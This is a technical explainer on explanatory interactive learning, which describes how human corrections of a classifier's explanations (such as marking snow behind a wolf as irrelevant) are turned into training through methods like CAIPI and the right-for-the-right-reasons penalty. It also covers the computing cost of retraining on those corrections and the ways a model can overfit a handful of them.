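# Retraining cost and overfitting when models learn from scarce human feedback on their explanations

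## How people correct a model through its explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, a person helps train a machine-learning model by correcting the reasons behind its answers as well as the answers themselves. The model explains what each prediction was based on, and the person marks what is wrong with the explanation. In a standard example, an image classifier labels a husky as a wolf because there is snow behind the dog. Anyone who looks at the explanation can mark the snow as irrelevant. Incorporating that correction into the model is harder because it usually requires more training. Retraining on all the data takes a lot of computation, while training on only a few corrections tends to make the model overfit.

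The husky example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which proposed the explanation method LIME. The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features, converted to a probability) on features from an early layer of a ready-made neural network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch along the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

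Snow is a *spurious feature* here because it goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Such features are also called shortcuts, confounders or Clever Hans cues, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's posture. They also occur in data where nobody has planted them. A text classifier in the same paper, trained to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, scored 94.0% on held-out posts from its own collection but 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. It had relied heavily on header lines and authors' names, and removing many such words by hand raised its score on the web pages to 69.0%. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to the training objective, which is to minimise average error on the data at hand. A spurious feature lowers that error as well as a sound one does. Neither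 a larger model nor naive further training easily removes the problem.

To find out what a classifier used, researchers often compute an *attribution*, which scores each input feature by how much it influenced the output. LIME makes many altered copies of the input with parts missing, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. In the husky experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course first looked at ten predictions, eight of them right. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the attributions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small, and the experiment did not include correcting the classifier. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues,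 2022) extends the example by adding a *correction*, in which the user marks the snowy region as something the model should not use.

### The loop, and why a label is not enough

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes the procedure as a loop. It starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples and a model $f$ fitted to a small labelled set. In each round, the program picks an example $x$ from the pool, typically one for which the model's prediction is uncertain. The model predicts a label $\hat{y} = f(x)$, and an explanation method generates an explanation of the prediction. A person looks at the example, prediction and explanation, then gives the right label and, if the explanation is wrong, a correction. In the paper's experiments, the correction is a list of components, such as words, that the explanation counted as relevant but the person considers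 irrelevant. The program adds this feedback to the training data and updates the model. The rounds continue until the model is good enough or the limit on questions is reached. The paper's own system, CAIPI, updates the model by refitting it on all the data collected so far.

Without the explanation and the correction, this loop is ordinary active learning, in which people supply only labels. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) split the full loop into four modules (select, explain, obtain feedback, revise) and compared six methods. All six picked examples at random and took a marked region as feedback, so they differed only in how they computed the explanation and revised the model. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) applies the loop to classifiers that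 assign a gender to the person in a photograph.

Correcting the explanation matters because, as Friedrich and colleagues put it, a label can correct a model only when its prediction was wrong. The classifier got eight of the ten husky and wolf predictions right, but it relied on the snow to do so, and confirming those eight labels would not fix that.

The arithmetic of training makes the reason plain. When gradient descent trains a logistic regression, one example changes the weight $w_j$ of feature $j$ by

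$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,(y - p)\,x_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $y$ is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a husky, $p$ is the model's probability of "wolf", and $x_j$ is the strength of the feature in the photograph. Take a wolf on snow with $p = 0.95$. The factor $y - p$ is 0.05, so the weights hardly move, and the weight on snow goes up slightly along with the rest. For a husky on snow with $p = 0.9$ the factor is −0.9. The weight on snow drops, and so does the weight on every other feature present in the picture. The label enters only through $y - p$, a single number common to all the features, and it cannot pick out the snow. Enough labelled huskies in snow and wolves on grass would sort this out eventually, by breaking the correlation. A correction is an attempt to get there with one picture.

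Teso and Kersting distinguish three outcomes. If the prediction and explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label but doesn't correct the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person corrects the explanation. Under these rules, the person would relabel the misclassified husky without mentioning the snow, but would correct the explanation for a correctly classified wolf on snow. However, a classifier that relies on snow is likely to be confident about wolves on snow, so a program that asks about uncertain cases will tend to skip the pictures where a correction would help most.

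### What people correct

People usually correct attributions over pixels or words, marking features as irrelevant or, less often, as relevant. Friedrich and colleagues point out that wrong reasons are easier to name than right ones, since the relevant part of an image is usually much smaller than the irrelevant part. Rewarding a model for relying on the dog in a photo also does not guarantee that it stops relying on the snow.

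An explanation can also consist of the training examples that contributed most to a prediction. A model may classify a husky as a wolf because someone mislabelled a similar training photograph. The person giving feedback then relabels that photograph or judges whether its influence is justified.

Explanations in terms of named concepts resolve an ambiguity in attributions. If an attribution highlights a red sports car, the model may have used the presence of a car, the type of car or its colour, and the highlighting is the same in each case. In models that compute their answers from concepts alone, such as concept bottleneck models, a person can remove a concept or change how much it counts. Teso and colleagues describe one system in which a single click marks a learned visual part as invalid in every image that contains it.

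Rules summarise a model's behaviour over many cases, for example "approve the loan if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24". People correct a rule by changing a threshold or deleting a clause such as "gender = male". A single edit affects many cases in a fairly predictable way, but different experts can make contradictory edits.

Some forms of feedback take less effort. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees a photograph beside an altered copy and only has to accept or discard the copy as a training example.

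### EluciDebug, where the update costs almost nothing

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, describe an email program, EluciDebug, that changes as soon as the user corrects it. It sorts messages into folders with a multinomial naive Bayes classifier. For each folder $c$ the classifier multiplies the folder's share of all messages by the probability, in that folder, of each word in the new message, and the folder with the highest product wins. The probability of word $n$ in folder $c$ is

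$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}.$$

Here $F_{nc}$ is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and $p_{nc}$ is how many imaginary occurrences are added, normally 1, to keep the probability above zero. The program shows every word it uses as a pair of bars, one per folder. When a user drags a bar up, $p_{nc}$ rises.

This update takes little work because the program does not have to go back through the messages. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 90 times in total in the hockey folder, and "goalie" accounts for four of those occurrences. Its probability is (1 + 4) / (10 + 90) = 0.05. If a user drags the bar to raise $p_{nc}$ from 1 to 11, the probability becomes 15 / 110, or about 0.14. Each "goalie" in a new message now counts nearly three times as much towards hockey. As a predictable side effect, the other words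 in the folder lose about a tenth of their probability.

Kulesza and colleagues tested this on 77 people with little or no programming experience, who had 30 minutes to teach the program to separate hockey messages from baseball messages. The program started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty participants had the explanations and the word controls, and the other 37 could only label messages. The first group's classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the second group's (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1). Each action by the first group also improved the score about twice as much as each action by the second.

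That result depends on the classifier using only a short list of words. When the researchers recomputed the scores using every word in the labelled messages, the labellers had the higher score, 0.94 to 0.87. They had labelled an average of 182 messages each, compared with 47 in the other group, and they never scored higher when both groups had taken the same number of actions. A correction therefore helped the classifier more than a label did, but labelling could still give better results where labels were plentiful and quick to give.

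Naive Bayes suits this kind of editing because each adjustable number belongs to one word in one folder, so users can correct the model by changing the explanation they see on the screen. Kulesza and colleagues chose it for that reason and left open whether other models would work.

People can still correct a less transparent model by removing some of its inputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, crowd workers with no machine-learning background read explanations of the newsgroup classifier and deleted words that looked irrelevant. The researchers then retrained the classifier. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of human time and produced a classifier that did much better on the web pages. The classifier was a support vector machine, whose inner workings mean little to a lay reader, but the method worked because its inputs were words that people could remove and because training on a small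 text collection is quick.

A deep image network has no single input or weight for snow that a person could edit. The same pixel is snow in one photograph and fur in the next, and whatever detects snow is generally spread over many weights that also help to detect other things. A program calculates the attribution map from all those weights, so erasing the snow from the map leaves the network unchanged. Correcting the network requires training, which is a search for new weights that produce a different map.

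### Refitting, fine-tuning and overfitting

There are two obvious ways to run that search. A *refit* trains the model again on the whole training set with the corrections added. *Fine-tuning* continues the training of an already trained model, often on much less data than it first saw, and in the extreme case on the corrections alone. If $D$ is the original training set and $C$ the set of corrections, a refit looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

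$$\sum_{i \in D} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{k \in C} r_k(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ measures the error on a training example and $r_k$ measures how far the model still violates a correction. Fine-tuning on the corrections alone starts from the existing weights and drops the first sum.

The first sum takes most of the computation. With a million training images and ten corrections, a pass over the full training set processes 100,000 times as many examples as a pass over the corrections. A loop that refits after every round repeats that full pass each time, while a person waits. Teso and colleagues warn that repeated long delays drive users away.

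The first sum also helps preserve what the model has already learned. When it is included, a change that stops the network using snow but makes it confuse cats with foxes raises the total, so training steers away from that change. Without it, any weights that satisfy the ten corrections score equally well, including weights that merely recognise those ten photographs. Such weights are an example of *overfitting*, which means fitting the given examples or corrections in a way that does not carry over to new cases. Refitting with the old photographs also has a weakness, because using snow still improves the score on them, which works against the corrections. Still, the basic trade-off is that keeping the first sum helps prevent overfitting but makes each update take more computation.

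### Why corrections are scarce

Ten thousand varied corrections would themselves provide much of that anchor, but people rarely supply nearly that many, partly because corrections take time. *What's the Point* (2015) puts a yes-or-no label at one second per object class and the outline of a single object at 79 seconds. A whole image in its dataset takes 20.0 seconds to label and 239.7 to outline fully. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) reports a narrower gap for another image collection, with 28.8 seconds to name an object's category and 79.2 to outline it. Both papers' figures are for careful outlines, and a rough box is often enough for a correction. Words also take less time than careful outlines. The crowd workers who cleaned the newsgroup classifier spent 3.6 minutes on ten documents, or about 22 seconds each.

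Some corrections require expertise. Most people can tell that snow is not part of a wolf, but it takes a radiologist to know which part of an X-ray a diagnosis should ignore. Non-experts' corrections are more likely to contain mistakes, and people make mistakes even on easy material. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, asked 713 people to check boxes that a fictitious classifier had supposedly drawn around blurred faces, and to move the misplaced ones within six seconds. In the first of two experiments, participants' boxes covered about 76% of the true face area on average, 88% on easy images and 62% on hard ones. Coverage was 80% when the original box was already right and 69% when it needed moving.

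People also lose patience, though there is less evidence for this. Participants in the second of those experiments were still at 78% in their second batch of 40 images, so short sessions seem manageable. One of the label-only participants in the EluciDebug study said, "That was a long 30 minutes." Kulesza and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people gave up on a debugging tool that had not proved useful after a few tries. A slow update may therefore lead people to give fewer corrections, as well as using computing time.

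For these reasons, many experiments replace the person with a *simulated user*, a program that gives corrections from known ground truth. In most of the experiments in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, the simulated user is a teacher network trained on data free of the spurious correlation. A simulated user can answer thousands of questions without fatigue or misplaced boxes, so results obtained with it may overstate how well a method would work with a few dozen imperfect corrections from people.

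## Training on corrections and what each update costs

A correction such as "ignore the snow" has to be turned into either training examples or a change to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. CAIPI turns it into new training examples. The "right for the right reasons" method adds a term to the loss that grows when the model uses a marked feature. Most other methods are variations on these two, and in their standard form they also train on the old data again.

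### Copies with the irrelevant part changed

When a user marks the snow behind a correctly classified wolf as irrelevant, CAIPI copies the photograph, replaces the snow, keeps the label "wolf" and adds the copy to the training set. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) allow the replacement to be random values, some alternative value, or the same component from another training example of the same class. If the user marks several components, CAIPI makes $c$ copies for each. It then refits the model on the whole training set and asks about the next example.

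Copies can single out the snow, which a label alone cannot do. Take the logistic regression from the previous section, with the background coded as +1 for snow and −1 for grass. The model gives the original photograph a 0.95 probability of "wolf" and a copy on grass only 0.40. Training on both changes the weight on the background by

$$\Delta w_{\text{snow}} = \eta\,(1-0.95)(+1) + \eta\,(1-0.40)(-1) = -0.55\,\eta.$$

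The weight on any animal feature that equals 1 in both pictures rises by $0.65\,\eta$. The weight on snow keeps falling until it reaches zero, the only point at which the two probabilities are equal. However, the original pictures of wolves on snow are still in the training set and push the weight back up, so a few copies may not be enough.

Teso and Kersting's largest test used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with a 4×4 grey patch added to a random corner of each picture. The shade of the patch indicated the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A small neural network trained without corrections scored 97.8% on the training pictures and 48.2% on the test pictures. Adding one corrected copy of each training picture, with the patch randomised, raised test accuracy to 82.1%. Three copies gave 85.1% and five gave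 85.8%.

These are large gains, but the experiment is weak evidence about scarce feedback. A simulated user corrected every training picture without error, and adding five copies of each made the training set six times its original size. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight in training when the corrections are imperfect.

The other experiments chose examples one at a time. In one, a model classified 5×5 coloured images that satisfied either both of two rules or neither, so the labels fit both rules equally well. One rule concerned the four corners and the other the top middle pixels. The effect of the same feedback depended on the model. Corrections had little effect on a support vector machine with an L2 penalty, which tends to spread weight over many features and could use both rules together. They clearly steered a version with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights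 to exactly zero.

In the other experiment, a logistic regression classified newsgroup posts while a simulated user marked words that the explanation wrongly treated as relevant. With these corrections, the model's explanations were consistently better than those of a model trained on labels alone.

A patch in the corner of an image is easy to change, but the snow behind a wolf is harder to change without making the picture look odd, and some later methods use image generators for it. CAIPI's main advantage is that it needs no access to the model's internals. Any model that learns from examples can learn from the altered copies, including a decision forest, which has no gradients to penalise.

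### Examples generated from edited rules

Rules reach many cases at once, and Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, use the ones that people have edited to generate training examples for tabular data. After a user lowers the minimum age for a loan, for example, FROTE goes through the following steps:

1. It selects training rows that satisfy the edited rule.
2. For each row, it finds the five nearest neighbours that also satisfy the rule, whatever their labels. It builds a new row by picking numbers at random between the row and one neighbour, and by taking the neighbours' most common value for each category.
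3. It gives the new row the label that the edited rule prescribes.
4. It retrains the model with the new rows. It keeps them only if they improve a score that combines agreement with the edited rules and performance on cases the rules do not cover.

The loop stops after a set number of iterations (200 in the experiments) or once FROTE has added the maximum number of new rows. When a rule is so new that few training rows satisfy it, FROTE drops some of the rule's conditions until enough rows qualify, then generates new rows with values that satisfy the full rule. The user can also let FROTE relabel old rows that contradict the rule.

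Alkan and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets, ranging from 569 to 45,222 rows, with three types of classifier. The edited rules came from a program rather than from people. It extracted rules from a model, altered them at random, and kept those that covered between 5% and 25% of the data. Generating rows usually gave a better result than relabelling alone, and it helped most when no training row satisfied the edited rules. The average gains were modest, ranging from 0.000 to 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1 across datasets and classifiers. In every case, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the average gain.

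Choosing the starting rows at random worked about as well as an optimisation that favoured rows near the model's decision boundary. Alkan and colleagues suggest that the optimisation may overfit by choosing rows that raise the score on the enlarged training set but not on new data. They also found that, past a certain point, adding more generated rows hurt overall performance more than it improved agreement with the rules.

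A single edit on the largest dataset applies to at least 2,261 rows, far more examples than marking a photograph affects, but the program may retrain the model 200 times to incorporate one set of edits. Alkan and colleagues stopped any run that took more than 24 hours. This much retraining is workable for small tabular classifiers but would take a great deal of computation for a large image network.

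### Penalising the explanation

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the training examples alone and change the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial \log \hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}.$$

The index $n$ runs over the examples, $d$ over the input features and $k$ over the classes. The value $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the model's probability for that class. The value of feature $d$ in example $n$ is $x_{nd}$. The user's corrections are in $A$, where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ is irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 otherwise. The model's weights are $\theta_i$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ scale the second and third terms.

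The first term is cross-entropy, the usual measure of wrong answers, and the last is weight decay, which discourages large weights. The middle term uses the *input gradient* $g_{nd}$, which is how much the model's output would change if a feature changed slightly. Squaring it penalises influence in either direction. An uncorrected example has only zeros in $A$, so it adds nothing to this term. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant features because nobody knows in advance how large a gradient on a relevant feature should be.

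In a two-class logistic regression for the wolf on snow, the log-probabilities of the two classes add up to $\log p + \log(1-p)$, and the derivative of that sum with respect to the snow feature is $(1-2p)\,w_{\text{snow}}$. Squaring this derivative at $p = 0.95$ gives a penalty of $0.81\,\lambda_1 w_{\text{snow}}^2$. If $p$ is held fixed, the penalty's slope with respect to the weight on snow is $1.62\,\lambda_1 w_{\text{snow}}$. On the same photograph, the gradient from the label has a factor of only 0.05 and pushes the weight up. With a sensible $\lambda_1$, training on a photograph that the model already classifies correctly can therefore reduce the model's use of snow. The penalty can also shrink without removing this dependence, a problem covered in the next section.

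A deep network has no such short formula for the input gradient. The program has to calculate it by backpropagation, working back from the output to the pixels. To reduce the penalty, it then has to know how that gradient would change if each weight changed:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\left(\frac{\partial \log \hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\right).$$

This requires differentiating a second time, through the backward pass just completed, while keeping the intermediate results in memory. The method therefore works only for differentiable models.

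Ross and colleagues tried the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey patch like the one described above. Without corrections, a small network scored 99.6% on the training digits and 55% on the test digits. When they marked the patch as irrelevant in every training image, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as when the network was trained on clean digits. In Teso and Kersting's clothing test, the penalty gave 85.3%, close to the result with three or five copies.

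In an experiment closer to the case of scarce feedback, Ross and colleagues trained a network on small coloured images with two possible rules. The penalty needed about 1,000 corrected examples, or 5% of the dataset, to switch the network from one rule to the other, but 50 were enough when every training batch included corrected examples. Real photographs may well need more, since these images were tiny and every correction marked the same four corners. Still, the result suggests that the number of corrections needed depends partly on how often training reuses them.

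The same paper also describes a procedure for data that nobody has annotated. The program trains a model, then trains another with a penalty on the features that had the largest input gradients, and repeats. An expert then chooses between models that reached similar accuracy for different reasons. On the digits with grey patches, one repeat was enough to recover the accuracy of training on clean data. The procedure takes little of the expert's time, but each candidate model requires a complete training run.

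### Other explanations, other penalties

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, take the gradient at the last convolutional layer of an image network instead of at the input. This layer represents the image as a coarse grid of detected patterns. GradCAM, a widely used explanation method, weights those patterns by the gradient of the class score and displays the result as a heat map. In the loss, the grid values $h_{nd}$ replace the pixels $x_{nd}$, and the program downsamples the user's mask to match. Corrections then apply to regions rather than single pixels, and the program has fewer layers to differentiate through.

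The researchers used this version on 2,410 images of sugar beet leaves, in which a network had to distinguish healthy tissue from tissue infected with a fungus. The network first reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) using hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths beyond red, green and blue. But its GradCAM heat maps often highlighted the nutrient gel around the leaf. A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and the researchers turned that judgement into a mask for every image. Retraining with the penalty moved the heat maps onto the leaves but lowered balanced accuracy to 95%.

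There was no clean test set, so Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background in the test images. With one replacement, the corrected network scored 87% and the original scored 81%. With another, the corrected network scored 82%, while the original fell to 50%, which is chance level for two classes. One expert judgement could be applied to thousands of images because the irrelevant part was always the background, which the researchers could mask in each image.

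Contextual decomposition (CDEP) splits the activations at each layer into a part that comes from the marked features and a part that comes from everything else. The loss penalises the first part at the output. Because the split happens in the forward pass, training needs only first derivatives, but the program has to carry two sets of activations through the network.

"Right for better reasons" (RBR) uses influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if a training example changed slightly. It penalises influence that runs through the marked features. Calculating influence exactly requires the second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights. For a network with a million weights, that is a trillion numbers, so programs have to approximate the calculation.

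HINT does the opposite and rewards the network for using the region that a person marked as relevant. That would not have suited Schramowski and colleagues' study of leaves. Their biologist could rule out the gel as irrelevant, but even an expert does not know which part of a leaf should show an early infection.

### How the methods compare

Friedrich and colleagues compared all of these except FROTE on three image datasets. One contains digits and another clothing, both with a patch that reveals the class, and the third, ISIC19, contains photographs of skin lesions. The accuracies below are for test images. The last column is a "wrong reason" score for the clothing data, which measures how strongly an explanation highlights the patch, so lower is better. Each network has three scores, one each for input gradients, GradCAM and LIME.

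| Method | How it uses the correction | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions | Wrong-reason score (gradient / GradCAM / LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 25.0 / 34.8 / 57.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty | penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 0.0 / 24.2 / 27.4 |
| GradCAM penalty | penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 2.1 / 4.6 / 38.1 |
| RBR | penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 6.0 / 16.0 / 34.9 |
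| CDEP | penalty | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 15.9 / 39.1 / 40.2 |
| HINT | reward | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 29.4 / 27.8 / 51.4 |
| CAIPI copies | added examples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 8.1 / 24.4 / 31.1 |

No method was best on every measure. RBR was the most accurate on the digits. The input-gradient penalty was the most accurate on the clothing, slightly above the 89.1% that an uncorrected network reached on clothing without patches. HINT did not change accuracy on the clothing, perhaps because a network can use the shape of a shoe and the patch together. No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions, and RBR lowered it by about eight points, with results that varied widely between runs.

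The wrong-reason scores depend heavily on the explanation method used to measure them. The network trained with the input-gradient penalty scored 0.0 when measured with input gradients, meaning the patch no longer appeared in the explanation, but it still scored 24.2 with GradCAM and 27.4 with LIME. The GradCAM penalty likewise did best when measured with GradCAM. A low score from the explanation method used in training is therefore weak evidence that the network has stopped using the feature, and a different explanation method is a fairer check.

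Some of the scores rose, although Friedrich and colleagues describe them as falling for every method on every dataset. On the clothing data, CDEP's GradCAM score went from 34.8 to 39.1, and HINT's input-gradient score went from 25.0 to 29.4.

### Corrections in gender classification

Datasets with added patches are convenient because researchers know where the shortcut is. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* used ordinary photographs with no planted cue. The first author labelled 915 people as female and 915 as male in MS COCO pictures that each showed one person. The training, validation and test sets contain 1,198, 257 and 257 pictures, a total of 1,712 rather than the 1,830 labelled.

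The researchers trained a ready-made image network, EfficientNet-B0, for 20 epochs (passes through the training set). In each round of correction they selected five photographs and used existing outlines of the people to simulate a user who marks everything outside the person as irrelevant. They tried three ways of using the outlines. The first, CAIPI, made one, three or five copies of each photograph with the background altered, for example by inverting or shifting its colours. The second was the "right for the right reasons" penalty, and the third combined the two. They also compared selecting photographs with uncertain classifications against selecting ones the network classified correctly with over 90% confidence. In all, they ran 22 corrected versions.

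The uncorrected network classified 74.58% of test photographs correctly, and 74% of its attribution fell on the background. The results below are for a selection of the corrected versions.

| Version | Photographs chosen | Accuracy | Attribution on background | Share of errors on men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 74.58% | 74% | 46.2% / 53.8% |
| CAIPI, 1 copy | uncertain | 75.42% | 70% | 47.2% / 52.8% |
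| CAIPI, 5 copies | uncertain | 71.19% | 82% | 51.3% / 48.7% |
| CAIPI, 5 copies | confident | 66.10% | 58% | 48.0% / 52.0% |
| Penalty, GradCAM | confident | 71.12% | 67% | 47.4% / 52.6% |
| Combined, GradCAM, 1 copy | confident | 73.32% | 51% | 47.1% / 52.9% |

The combined method with one copy looks like the best compromise, since it moved a good deal of the attribution onto the person and lost little accuracy. Adding copies did not reliably help. With photographs the network was confident about, five copies put more of CAIPI's attribution on the person but lowered accuracy by over eight points. Five copies of photographs it was uncertain about made it rely on the background more than before. Confident photographs worked better in most comparisons, which fits the previous section's point that a model tends to be confident where its shortcut is present.

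The evidence on gender bias is weaker. On 257 test photographs, the uncorrected network's figures work out at about 30 errors on men and 35 on women, compared with about 42 and 45 for CAIPI with five copies and confident photographs. With CAIPI, the errors are more evenly balanced, but there are more of them for both groups. At its most accurate, CAIPI classifies only about two more photographs correctly than the uncorrected network. The study used one small dataset and simulated users who drew precise outlines, so these differences could easily change with another sample or if real people drew rougher outlines.

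### What an update costs

Most of these papers report accuracy in detail and say little about computing time, but a simple example gives a sense of the quantities. Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples and a person works through 20 rounds, giving 10 corrections in each. The program makes 10 copies for each correction, which adds 100 examples per round, and refits for 10 epochs. Round $t$ then trains on $50{,}000 + 100t$ examples ten times over. The total number of example passes is

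$$\sum_{t=1}^{20} 10\,(50{,}000 + 100t) = 10{,}210{,}000.$$

The 200 corrections take about 51,000 passes each, almost all of them over old data. The copies account for only 210,000 passes across all the corrections, or about 2% of the total, so making fewer copies would save very little. A penalty avoids copies but still needs about ten million passes if the program refits after every round.

The penalty also requires extra derivatives, but only for corrected examples, because it is zero for the rest. By the last round of the example, 200 of 50,000 training examples have corrections, so a program that skips the others adds little work. If every image has a mask, every training step takes more computation. Training may also take longer to converge. Schramowski and colleagues' hyperspectral network, trained from the same starting weights each time, needed 200 to 280 epochs with the penalty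 and 100 without it.

Storage is a smaller problem. The 2,000 copies enlarge the training set by 4%. If they are colour images of 224×224 pixels, they take up about 300 megabytes uncompressed. A penalty requires storing only the 200 masks, about 1.3 megabytes at one bit per pixel. Copies become a problem when there are many corrections, as in the clothing experiment, where the training set grew sixfold.

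Computing explanations can take a surprising amount of time. Ross and colleagues measured it on a laptop with code they had not optimised, and offer the figures only as a guide to scale:

| Data | LIME, per explanation | Input gradient, per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flower and tumour measurements | 0.03 s | 0.000019 s |
| Small coloured images | 1.03 s | 0.000013 s |
| Digits with a patch | 1.54 s | 0.000045 s |
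| Newsgroup posts | 2.59 s | 0.000520 s |

LIME runs the model on every altered copy it makes of an input, while an input gradient takes about as much computation as one prediction. At the rates for digits, explaining all 50,000 examples once would take over 21 hours with LIME and about two seconds with gradients. A person in the example sees only ten explanations per round, which LIME could produce in about 15 seconds. But LIME's random sampling can give different explanations for the same picture, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times for each explanation and kept the components that came up most often. Doing the same here would raise the wait to two and a half minutes per round.

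Users of a penalty also have to choose $\lambda_1$. They usually try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on validation data. But validation data normally contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a model that uses the shortcut can score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are about equally large. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten in either direction made little difference, but a much larger value made the network's predictions no better than guessing.

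That advice does not always remove the need to search. Schramowski and colleagues chose $\lambda_1$ by looking at the resulting explanations, which takes a person's time as well as computing time. For their network on ordinary colour images of the leaves, they tried values from 0.1 to 1,000, and none gave acceptable explanations in every run. If each trial is a full training run, testing five values raises the ten million passes to fifty million.

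The user has to wait for most of this computation. On a machine that trains on 1,000 images a second, each refit in the example takes over eight minutes, and the 20 rounds take nearly three hours, not counting the time spent computing explanations or trying values of $\lambda_1$. The program could refit overnight instead, but the user would then not see what one correction changed before giving the next.

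Training only on each round's new copies takes 1,000 passes per round, or about one second on the same machine. The whole session needs 20,000 passes, about 1/500 as many as refitting. But this training leaves out the 50,000 old examples, so nothing in it preserves the old behaviour while the network adjusts all its weights to fit 100 altered copies of ten photographs.

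## Why a model overfits a handful of corrections

EfficientNet-B0, the network in the gender-classification study, has about five million weights, and ten corrected photographs rule out very few of the values those weights could take. The result of fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the starting weights and may not be what the person had in mind.

### Three failures and how to test for them

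When someone tells a wolf classifier to ignore snow, the update can fail in three ways. The network may ignore snow only in the annotated photographs and keep using it in all the others. It may stop using snow but switch to another spurious feature, such as the pine trees that often stand behind wolves. Or it may undergo *catastrophic forgetting*, losing skills it had before, such as telling cats from foxes.

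A good score on the ten corrected photographs is compatible with all three failures, so each one needs its own test.

| Test | Correction holds only on annotated photographs | Network has switched to pine trees | Network has forgotten other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the snow in the corrected photographs | Predictions stay the same | Predictions stay the same | Predictions stay the same |
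| Replace the snow in new photographs | Predictions change | Predictions stay the same | Predictions stay the same |
| Replace the pine trees in new photographs | Predictions stay the same | Predictions change | Predictions stay the same |
| Classify cats and foxes | Score stays the same | Score stays the same | Score falls |

The table lists the failures separately, but one update can have several at once. The pine-tree test also works only if somebody suspects the pine trees, and some faults do not show up in any available example.

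A lower score on the old wolf photographs is harder to interpret. If the wolves in those photographs also usually stand in snow, a network that stops using snow will probably lose some accuracy on them even though the correction worked. Telling cats from foxes is a clearer test of forgetting because snow does not help with that task.

### Why a correction spreads in a linear model but not in a deep one

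In a linear model with the score $f = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$, where $x_1$ is evidence from the animal and $x_2$ is a spurious patch (0 if absent, 1 if present), the gradient on $x_2$ is 0.5 for every input. If a person marks the patch as irrelevant in one photograph and training penalises the squared gradient there, the model can lower the penalty only by shrinking the weight on $x_2$. Once that weight reaches zero, the patch no longer affects the score of any photograph, including those nobody has looked at.

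In practice, training on the labels raises the weight again as long as the patch helps predict them. In logistic regression, the model can also avoid the penalty from the previous section without lowering the weight, because the factor $(1-2p)$ makes the penalty zero at $p = 0.5$. The correction helps on other inputs only if $x_2$ means the same thing in every input, which is true of a word count but not of a single pixel.

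A deep network's gradient differs from one region of the input space to another. Many networks use the function relu($z$), which equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A very small network could compute

$$f = x_1 + x_2 - \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - 0.5).$$

| Patch | Score | Gradient on $x_2$ | Penalty (squared gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, $x_2 = 0$ | $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Present, $x_2 = 1$ | $x_1 + 0.5$ | 0 | 0 |

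Here the score rises until $x_2$ reaches 0.5 and then levels off. The gradient measures only the slope at one point, so if a person marks the patch in a photograph that contains it, the penalty there is zero and training has nothing to correct. Adding the patch still raises the score by 0.5, the same amount as in the linear model.

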